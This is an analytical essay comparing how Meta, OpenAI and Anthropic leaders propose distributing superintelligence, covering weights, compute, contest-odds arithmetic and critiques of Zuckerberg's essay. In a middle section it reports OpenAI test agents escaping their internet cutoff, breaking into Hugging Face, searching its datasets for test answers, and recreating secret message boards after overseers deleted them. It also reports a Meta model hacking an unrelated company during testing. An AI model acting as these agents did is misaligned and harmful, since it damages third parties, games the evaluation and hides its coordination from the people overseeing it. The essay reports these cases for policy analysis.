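# Distributed and centralized visions of superintelligence at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

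## What it means to distribute or centralize superintelligence

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are American "frontier developers", companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, and still controls it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of his POLITICO interview. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In November 2026, Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

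Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei have each said in public who should hold superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Zuckerberg wants every individual to have it, Altman wants as many people as possible to have it through cheap access, and Amodei wants it held by a coalition of democracies that stays ahead of autocracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he also describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thinks it is likely if current trends hold for another year or two. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years.

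### Weights, compute, and the difference between training and running

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict text or attempt tasks, measures the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The developer repeats this process over enormous amounts of data, on thousands of chips, often for months.

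Running the model is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed while the chips calculate an answer to each question. A single answer takes little computation, but answering a billion people takes a great deal, so a developer is always dividing its chips between training the next model and serving the current one. "Compute" means the chips, data centers and electricity used for both.

People who use ChatGPT or Claude don't have access to the model's weights. They send messages to a data center, where the company runs the model and sends back its replies. The company can alter the model, raise the price or close the account. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to behave differently without asking anybody. A model has open weights when its developer posts them for anyone to download, usually under a licence and without the training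 data. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, calls such models "essentially the open-source version of AI", and Zuckerberg calls them "open source".

### The main statements, 2024 to November 2026

- 2024: Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites for its picture of AI systems distributing resources.
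- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg promises a superintelligence for each person in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, the subject a day later of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.
- 26 April 2026: Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five principles for OpenAI.
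- June 2026: Amodei proposes the coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg expands his letter into a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*.
- 23 August 2026: Altman warns in a podcast against control of AI by a few, as Wheatley reports.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated to that month by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
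- October 2026: Altman tells employees of three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.
- 29 October 2026: Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, publishes an interview with him.
- 18 November 2026: Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, writes on OpenAI's site, in a personal capacity, about how people can keep control of their institutions.
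- 25 November 2026: Mills reports that Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, have spoken up for keeping people in charge.
- 30 November 2026: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on such limits.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation.

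All three leaders warn against concentrated power, so these warnings do little to distinguish their positions. Zuckerberg opposes a superintelligence "centralized and restricted to a few institutions". Altman contrasts control by a handful of companies with decentralized power held by people. Amodei doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies, and wants checks on both. Outside the companies, the technologist Naam (2026) draws a starker contrast in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He favours spreading AI capabilities widely, and says that many people who work on AI safety would prefer fewer models under tight control.

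The contrast between distributing and centralizing doesn't specify who the recipients are. Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips freely among member states and deny them to adversaries, so whether it counts as wide distribution depends on which countries are considered. The contrast also doesn't specify what is being distributed.

### Five things that can be shared

Companies and researchers have used "democratizing AI" loosely for years. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among papers that explicitly discussed the theme, 75% stated no goal for democratization and 59% did not explain what would bring it about. When papers did state a goal, it was usually wider access and use.

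*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of democratizing AI. Democratizing *use* means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratizing *development* means helping more people contribute to designing and building it. Democratizing *profits* means sharing more widely the value that organisations gain from building and controlling advanced AI. Democratizing *governance* means giving more of the affected people influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared.

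For superintelligence, it helps to distinguish five things that can be distributed or centralized: use of a model, possession of its weights, compute, decisions about the model, and the economic gains from it. This list keeps Seger and colleagues' category of use unchanged. The biggest change is to development, which they treat as a broad category that includes shared models, access to compute, project support, education and tools for beginners. Weights and compute are listed separately here because they behave so differently. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, while an hour of chip time used by one person is unavailable to anyone else. A chip owner can also cut off a customer at short notice, but nobody can recall weights that have spread. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers and others it approved case by case. Within about a week someone had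 leaked them, and anyone could download them.

Model weights and computing power are of limited use without each other. The weights of a very large model are little use to a person who has no data center to run them in. A company that rents chips but has no weights must train a model or use weights that others have released. A developer can therefore share one freely and still keep control through the other.

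"Gains" here includes both company profits and the money and opportunity that users get from AI. Much of what the companies promise is for users, such as the new small businesses that Zuckerberg and Altman both expect. Counting only users' earnings would be misleading, though, because the developer's own profits may still go to a small group of shareholders. Seger and colleagues discuss spreading those profits through taxation, philanthropy and the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which a firm commits in advance to give away a meaningful share of any year's profits that exceed a set fraction of world output, for example 1%.

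"Decisions" is narrower than governance. It covers whether to train a given model, what values to train into it, when to release it and to whom, and when to withdraw it. Decisions are probably the hardest of the five to share well. National regulators have democratic standing, but their authority ends at the border. Open consultations tend to attract volunteers who represent only themselves. An assembly chosen by lot has a better claim to represent a population, and Meta has tried near-global versions, but a company that convenes one can still choose which questions it considers.

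Seger and colleagues put governance ahead of the rest because wide access is good only if the people it affects want it, and sometimes they will not. An AI system that designs medicines could also design poisons, so a public might well prefer that only a few licensed laboratories use it and that everyone gets the resulting drugs. Use would then be concentrated, while the decision and the gains would be widely shared. Seger and colleagues suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, build on this with a scale of milestones for moving decisions about AI into democratic processes.

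These distinctions help show what a promise includes and what it leaves out. In a line that Seger and colleagues quote, Altman wrote that he wanted "the benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) to be widely and fairly shared. His list covers gains, use and decisions, but not weights or compute.

### An invented company

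Suppose a company called Larkfield has built superintelligence. It serves a billion people for free and keeps its model weights private. It uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, and one person decides on every release.

| What can be shared | What Larkfield does | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A billion people use the released model for free; only Larkfield uses the newest one | Wide, but six months late |
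| Weights | No outsider has a copy | Concentrated |
| Compute | Every answer runs on chips that Larkfield controls, in amounts that it sets | Concentrated |
| Decisions | One person chooses what comes out and when | Concentrated in the extreme |
| Gains | Users keep what they make with the free service; Larkfield's profits go to its owners | Split |

Larkfield could truthfully advertise superintelligence for everyone, and it could double its audience to two billion without changing any other row of the table. The other rows can also change independently. If Larkfield published its weights, outsiders with enough chips could run the model as they pleased, but the same person would still decide what Larkfield trained next. If instead an elected board took over the release decisions, the weights might remain unpublished.

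The six-month delay matters more than it may seem to. Suppose Larkfield finishes a better model every six months. Each model then reaches the public just as its successor goes into internal use, so the public never has the best one. If Larkfield starts finishing a new model every three months, the public is always two models behind. The delay is still six months, but the gap in ability may be much larger, particularly if Larkfield uses the unreleased models to build the next ones. The internal lead also affects the gains, because even if a billion people use its free service, the company can spend those months trading, inventing or writing software with a tool that no competitor has.

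Larkfield may have good reasons to wait. Seger and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer releases progressively more powerful versions and studies how people use and misuse each one before releasing the next. Six months of safety testing would look the same in the table as six months of commercial exploitation. The two differ in what Larkfield does with the model during that time and in whether outsiders can check.

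### Two tests

Each company's vision can fail in two quite separate ways, and each calls for its own test.

One test is to assume that the company keeps every promise and its plan succeeds completely, then ask whether a few would still hold control. This separates the plan's design from doubts about the company's sincerity. The test considers who holds each of the five things, but mainly decisions, weights and compute, since whoever holds those can usually change the terms on which everyone else gets use and gains. Larkfield fails this test even with the best intentions, because a billion satisfied users have no say in what its one decision-maker does next. The few could also be a government or the members of an alliance. Meta adds AI itself as a possible holder, and a system that nobody could overrule would fail the test however many people it served.

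The other test is whether the company has backed its vision with a choice that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. Public statements require little sacrifice, and these leave room for retreat. Altman writes that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience against risk. In its 2025 letter, Meta promised to share superintelligence as broadly as possible and, in the same paragraph, to be careful about what it makes open source. Such caution may be wise, but it makes the statements weak evidence of what the companies will do. A company can also withdraw a free service with a month's notice, but it cannot withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and it would struggle to escape a legally binding promise to give away profits or a charter that lets outsiders overrule the chief executive.

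The best evidence of a company's vision is a choice that a company with the opposite aim would avoid. A new data center costs billions and is hard to undo, but it is weak evidence because a company would want one whether it meant to serve the whole world or to keep its best model for itself. Published weights are strong evidence for a vision based on wide access, while for one based on restriction, the better evidence is revenue turned away or a binding rule that the company accepts for itself as well as for its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which is the kind of claim worth checking.

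Passing this second test shows that a developer is committed, but the commitment may still be a bad idea. If a developer published the weights of a model that could design chemical weapons, the choice would be as costly and permanent as any, but most people would wish the developer had not made it.

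## Meta's case for a personal superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg set out his idea of a "personal superintelligence" in a one-page letter in July 2025 and an essay of about 6,500 words in August 2026. He describes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) that knows its owner well and works for them around the clock. He writes that his own agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback as he trains. It also plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter each weekend and orders the ingredients. He expects everyone to have an agent like this, and he promises free versions that billions of people can use.

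### From the letter to the essay

In a letter Meta published in 2025, Zuckerberg opposed companies that, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He objected to that purpose for AI and wanted people to direct it toward whatever they valued in their own lives. He gave safety only a few lines, citing it as a reason to be cautious about open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this caution as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases.

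A year later Zuckerberg had reversed the connection between sharing and safety. In the essay, he argues that the main danger is that a few people, companies or governments, or AI itself, will hold superintelligence, and that sharing it widely is the main protection. This argument does not appear in the letter, and Zuckerberg introduced it publicly over a few weeks. In July 2026 he launched a campaign with the slogan "the future is for everyone", which Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes as a contrast to rivals who promote fear. On 28 July he proposed a "balance of power" in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

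His tone on open source also changed. He now calls it a positive force, opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and promises that Meta will resume releasing some of its own.

Casey Newton points out in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer, that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay match Meta's commercial interests. Zuckerberg asks for faster data center approvals, continued export controls on chips, looser rules on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, is probably right about the match, but Zuckerberg's argument could still be sound.

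### The argument from conflicting values

Zuckerberg's argument has five steps:

1. People want different things, and no single objective answer exists to what makes the best life.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above other people's, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.
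4. These checks fail if one person, business, government or AI system holds far more superintelligence than the rest.
5. Everyone should therefore have a superintelligence that pursues their own goals.

The first two steps are plausible, but they prove less than Zuckerberg needs. Suppose one neighbour wants to play the drums at night and the other wants to sleep. A single superintelligence that ruled on the matter would disappoint one of them. If each neighbour had their own superintelligent agent, the agents might find a compromise, such as soundproofing, but a single system could find it too. If no compromise exists, somebody still has to decide, and one neighbour still loses. Spreading superintelligence can prevent the same party from deciding every dispute and give the loser some means to contest the decision, even though it doesn't make conflicting values compatible. This advantage is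 a better argument for Zuckerberg's position than the claim that a single system could not please everyone.

Giving each person a superintelligence is also only one of many alternatives to having a single one. Ten companies, several governments, or public laboratories controlled by a parliament could hold superintelligence instead. Zuckerberg models his idea of balanced power on democratic government, but democracies divide power among a few institutions, such as courts and legislatures, and do not give every citizen an equal share of military force.

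Zuckerberg doesn't want everyone to have an equal share either. He expects police and armed forces to have more compute than the criminals they face, and in some cases more advanced models. He also wants developers to give the US government "training checkpoints", copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials can repair weaknesses in important systems before the public gets the finished model. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the government would be much stronger than any individual in the balance he proposes. To restrain the government, he relies on individuals having powerful agents of their own, a private mode that no company or government can look into, and a rule that officials may restrict people's access only when truly necessary. He doesn't explain who would enforce the rule against a government with better models.

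The third step, about competing interests, has another weakness. Checks work best when the parties are independent, and a billion agents running the same model are not very independent. If the model has a flaw, they all have it, and a company that can update the model can change all of them at once. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, saying the balance would be stronger with several frontier developers whose models have different values. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026), agrees with him about open source and decentralization despite years of campaigning against Meta. But Lane adds that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if they were fully open source (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

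Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, argues that even if Meta's plan succeeded completely and everybody had an agent, the companies with the data centers would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. People would feel that they held the power because their agents were so personal, but a few companies would control the infrastructure those agents depend on. Zuckerberg offers to let Meta's board approve the safety criteria for releases, which would limit his own discretion but keep the decision inside the company.

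Brandtzaeg, who studies media at the University of Oslo, also doubts that individual empowerment can solve collective problems such as climate change and pandemics. If a thousand fishing crews share one fishing ground and each has an agent that is very good at finding fish, the crews will deplete the fishing ground sooner. But the agents might also help the crews agree on quotas and detect cheating. The outcome depends on whether the crews have a way to make binding agreements, and more capable agents don't provide one by themselves.

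### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg supports his argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure. If only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would become more dynamic.

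In each example, Zuckerberg compares one owner with universal ownership. The digital marketing trade publication PPC Land notes that he leaves out the case in between, where everyone has access but some people have much more of it. This is the most likely outcome under his plan, because Meta would give everyone a free version and auction extra compute to those who want to pay. As Brandtzaeg says, auctions allocate by purchasing power rather than need.

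A simple formula from the economics of contests shows how much this could matter. If one side puts in effort *a* and the other puts in *b*, the first side's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose a tenant and a landlord go to court over a deposit. They use the same superintelligent lawyer, and neither has the better case. The tenant uses the free version, which provides one unit of compute, and the landlord pays for ten. The landlord's chance of winning is 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%, and the tenant's is about 9%.

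If the tenant had no lawyer, *b* would be zero and the landlord would be certain to win, which corresponds to Zuckerberg's scenario of a single owner. If both spent the same amount, each would have a 50% chance, which corresponds to his scenario of universal ownership. Doubling everyone's compute would not change these odds, because only the ratio matters. Even if the tenant had a stronger case that made each unit of effort count three times as much, the landlord would still win 10/(10 + 3), or about 77% of the time.

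The formula assumes that extra compute improves a side's chance of winning at a particular rate. A more general version raises each side's effort to a power *r*, so that the chance of winning is *a<sup>r</sup>*/(*a<sup>r</sup>* + *b<sup>r</sup>*). Extra effort makes little difference when *r* is low and is decisive when *r* is high.

| Landlord's compute compared with the tenant's | Landlord's chance if *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 2 |
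|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 times | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times | 91% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows what *r* would be for superintelligent lawyers, and it surely varies between cases. A dispute over a deposit involves one lease, a few photographs and a small body of law. The free version might find every argument worth making, and then the landlord's extra compute would not help. In a patent suit with a million documents, extra compute would probably keep helping for much longer. Zuckerberg's conclusion is therefore most convincing for small disputes, which matter because many people now face them without a lawyer. By the basic formula, a tenant who now puts in a hundredth of the landlord's effort would win about 1% of the time. The free lawyer would raise that to about 9%, which is still very low.

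Competition between businesses differs from a lawsuit because the winner can spend its gains on the next round. Suppose two firms split a market according to the same formula, and each spends on compute in proportion to last year's sales. One starts with ten times the compute of the other. If *r* is 1, its lead stays at ten to one. If *r* is 2, the lead grows to 100 to one after a year and 10,000 to one after two. If *r* is 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 3.2 to one and then 1.8 to one, and the economy becomes more open, as Zuckerberg predicts. So his forecast depends on extra compute bringing steeply diminishing returns. He may be right, but elsewhere in the essay he writes that even a two-month lead in models is "incredibly valuable", which suggests that a small lead is worth a lot, at least to the developers themselves.

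### Attackers, defenders and Hugging Face

The cybersecurity example depends less on equal spending than on whether attack or defence is easier. An attacker needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed. But defenders have an advantage that litigants lack, because a repair one of them finds can protect everyone who runs the same software. Zuckerberg argues that open source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. He expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which would require a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified and nothing else.

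The years before that happens are more dangerous. If a new model can find flaws in old software, an attacker can use them on the day the model is released, while a hospital or a water company may take months to install the repairs. Zuckerberg proposes giving the government early checkpoints so that defenders get a head start without delaying the public release. That is possible only if the repairs take no longer than the rest of the training.

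As evidence, Zuckerberg mentions Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they got online through an unknown flaw in software called Artifactory. They then searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a more capable prototype available only to OpenAI staff. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

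The agents got in through a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines run their code, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI tools detected the intrusion, and its staff first tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying attack code from an attacker, and they blocked the work. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

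Zuckerberg writes that companies such as Hugging Face used open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to work out what the attackers had done. The example still supports him, because defenders urgently needed a capable model and only the open one would do the job. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. His company's business depends on open models, but other models did refuse the work.

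The incident doesn't establish that wide access favours defenders in general. GLM-5.2 helped after the break-in but did nothing to prevent it. Developers of closed models could also solve much of the problem without releasing weights, by approving security teams in advance and relaxing safeguards for them, but the developers would then decide who counts as a defender. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

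The attack also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that rival owners will check each other. It does illustrate Zuckerberg's warning about developers that keep their strongest models to themselves, since one of the models was an internal prototype. But nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. The company had lost control of its agents, and giving similar agents to a billion people would create many more chances for the same mistake. However, the victims would also have better tools. Hugging Face was also able to repair most of the damage by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its credentials.

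### Biology and physical materials

A pandemic is much harder to repair, and Amodei's objection centred on this. In late July 2026, about two weeks before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Amodei answered an open letter supporting open-weights models. According to PPC Land, 77 firms had signed the letter, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weights models. But he disputed the claim that broad access to AI capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

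His example was a person who uses a capable model to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. The attacker might need little time, while defenders would need years even in the best case, as they did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Equal access to a better model would speed up the whole attack but only the design stage of the defence, because defenders would still have to run trials, build factories and get doses to people.

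Amodei didn't claim to know that biology works this way, and he wanted governments to find out by requiring tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release.

Zuckerberg discusses biological risk in his essay without mentioning Amodei. He calls for humility because there are few precedents. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because biological attacks aren't profitable in the way that cyberattacks are. He would rather control the production and distribution of dangerous materials than restrict knowledge, and he expects this to be easier. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

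Controlling materials is a good idea whether Zuckerberg or Amodei is right about models. A person with a perfect recipe still needs ingredients and equipment, and governments have long experience of licensing these. But such controls work only if at least one necessary ingredient is scarce or easy to trace, and Amodei worries about attacks that use widely available ones. Neither of them shows which is the case. The historical record is also less reassuring than Zuckerberg suggests. Attacks may stay rare if they have been rare because few people want to commit them, but if the reason is that few people have the skill, giving everyone a superintelligence would remove that obstacle.

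Zuckerberg's plan to adjust after seeing harm is the weakest part of his answer. Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle an engineered pandemic or another harm that people can't learn from and correct in time. The problem is worse for open weights because the developer couldn't withdraw the model after the first attack. Waiting for evidence makes sense for most technologies, where early accidents are small, but much less sense when the first clear example of harm could kill millions of people.

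### Alignment to each user

"Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. According to Zuckerberg, most developers use it to impose their own values on everyone. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. In the essay that Meta published, he instead defines alignment as helping each person achieve their goals, "not ours", within important legal and safety boundaries.

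Many people would welcome this. An assistant that lectures its owner about exams is annoying, and a company with billions of users shouldn't settle moral questions for all of them. Zuckerberg's definition narrows Meta's influence but doesn't end it, because someone still has to set the boundaries. If Meta decides whether an agent may help a user write a cruel message, search for an ex-partner's address or avoid a tax, its values still shape what every agent does.

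The definition of alignment also leaves out everyone except the user. An agent perfectly aligned with a landlord can still ruin the tenant. Zuckerberg's answer is that the tenant has an agent too, so his theory of alignment depends on a balance of power between users and is weaker if compute is very unequal.

Zuckerberg goes further and argues that if billions of people come to use and scrutinize personal agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. He reasons that people will not adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive tasks, and will not trust agents that act against their interests. He adds that solving alignment in this sense should be enough for the checks and balances that make the future safe.

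The argument holds if its premises are true, but people often adopt things that harm them. They may fail to notice the harm, blame it on something else, or stay because everyone they know has joined. Meta's own products are the obvious test, because billions of people use them. A jury in New Mexico found that the company had misled users about the safety of its platforms and had enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. Brandtzaeg reports that, days before the essay appeared, a judge there ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms from its products, on top of an earlier $375 million penalty. A commentary in Tech Policy Press on the 2025 letter argued that Meta is very good at finding out what keeps people clicking, whether or not it is healthy for them. Personal agents are different from social networks, and many people get a great deal from social networks, but adoption by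 billions did not prove that Facebook and Instagram were aligned with their users' interests.

Adoption is a fair test of failures that users can see. If an agent keeps ordering salt instead of sugar, its owner will complain and then switch to another. But if it steers them toward a slightly worse mortgage each time they move house, they may never find out. A superintelligent agent could be much better at hiding such failures than its owner is at detecting them. The OpenAI incident shows that detection is already hard for specialists. Ella Markianos, also writing in Platformer, reports that the agents coordinated on secret message boards and recreated them after OpenAI found and deleted the first ones. Forlini reports that employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July, more than a week after the attack began. An ordinary user, with one agent and no access to its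 internal records, would have less chance of noticing.

Adoption by billions also can't confirm that agents are safe until billions of people depend on them. A developer needs evidence before release to know whether a model is safe, and PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg names no technical method of alignment.

### Can anyone control it?

Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked what makes Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called Meta's path one of human replacement and disempowerment, and wanted governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and steer developers toward tools that people can control.

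Aguirre could point to recent evidence. On 5 August, five days before the essay, Meta admitted that one of its own models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a Meta spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company, which had accidentally given the model internet access. That explains how the model got online, but not why it then broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test.

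If Aguirre is right, it makes little difference how widely superintelligence is shared, because none of its owners would control it. A world with many uncontrolled agents might still be safer than a world with one, if the agents restrained each other, but people would not control the outcome. Zuckerberg recognizes the danger that AI systems, particularly those that improve themselves, could escape human direction. He wants most of the world's AI to work on people's goals, and he wants developers to watch self-improving systems and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. This assumes that developers would recognize the behaviour while they could still stop it.

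Some Meta staff appear to want more caution. Newton notes that Dawn Song, the company's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 AI company employees who asked the US government in July 2026 to develop a framework for slowing AI development. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg did not join Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk when they all called for "pacing" in September.

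### The missing subject of advertising

PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram". Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and this money pays for the data centers that would run everybody's agents.

The essay's omission of advertising matters because advertising is where a user's goals and Meta's are most likely to conflict. For example, when the agent orders ingredients for Zuckerberg's daughter, the family presumably wants good flour at a fair price, while a flour company would pay Meta to have the agent choose its brand. An agent that follows Zuckerberg's definition of alignment would ignore the payment. If agents did this across billions of purchases, Meta would lose one of the most valuable advertising opportunities in the world. PPC Land finds no explanation in the essay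 of whose goals would prevail when a consumer's agent deals with an advertising system designed to benefit Meta and its advertisers.

The promised private mode raises a similar difficulty. Zuckerberg wants people to be able to use an agent without Meta seeing any of their information. In August 2026, Axios reported that Meta could use nearly every interaction with its existing assistant to train its AI systems, although it had recently added an incognito mode. If Meta makes the private mode the default, it will give up a lot of information that could help it sell advertisements, but most users probably won't use the mode if they have to find it in a menu.

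Advertising also complicates Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence will mainly invent things and not automate existing work. Meta's Advantage+ system automates choices about audiences, placements and budgets that media buyers used to make. It had reached an annual revenue rate above $75 billion by the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to Aguirre or to the point about advertising.

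## OpenAI's case for cheap and widely available superintelligence

Altman's promise resembles Zuckerberg's, but his argument is based on price. He argues that building more data centers makes AI cheaper, that cheap AI reaches everyone, and that people who have it hold power that would otherwise go to a few companies. He developed this argument over several years, during which OpenAI changed what it wanted to distribute more than once.

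### From AI to its benefits, and back

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as broadly and evenly as possible. It also promised to share any patents with the world.

The statement originally gave the goal as AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website today lacks "safely". That word made safety a limit on distribution, and Altman has had to put a similar limit into his later essays.

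On an early mission page, when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of AGI, which is different from spreading AGI itself. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI again promised broadly distributed benefits, committed to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. A laboratory could keep most of these promises without giving anyone else access to its AGI, provided it used the AGI to invent medicines that everyone could get.

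Altman said in a May 2024 interview on the All-In podcast that he wanted people to have free or inexpensive tools and "invent the future" themselves, rather than have a "magic AGI in the sky" invent it and shower it down on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* transcribes the interview.

### Universal basic compute

The All-In hosts also asked Altman about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Altman had already run an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. He now wondered about "universal basic compute" instead. Each person would get a share of the compute for GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

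Figures from Altman's later essays give a rough sense of how big a slice might be. If 8 billion people shared 10 gigawatts of AI data centers equally, each would have 1.25 watts, or 30 watt-hours a day. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so the slice would cover about 88 queries a day. That is plenty for a student with homework, but agents use far more. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that by July 2026, agents working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output OpenAI's staff generated each week.

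Under the proposal, each person would own their slice of compute, so a company would find it harder to take back than a free chatbot allowance. But a family that is short of rent will sell its slice, probably to a business, which leaves the family with a basic income and the business with the compute. The slice would also be worth selling only while compute was scarce. In the same interview, Altman said he hoped to reach "intelligence too cheap to meter", at which point nobody would pay for a slice.

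Sam Altman has not fully worked out how to make superintelligence widely available. In February 2025 he wrote in *Three Observations* that OpenAI was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", but that driving down the cost of intelligence might achieve the same result. He wanted one or the other because, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, he thought that technology would not bring equality by itself and that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up". Since then he has relied mainly on lowering prices.

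### More data centers and lower prices

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that once machines can build data centers, the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for thirty average queries a day would cost about 37 cents a year. This figure excludes chips, buildings and training, but it explains why he thinks almost anyone could afford AI.

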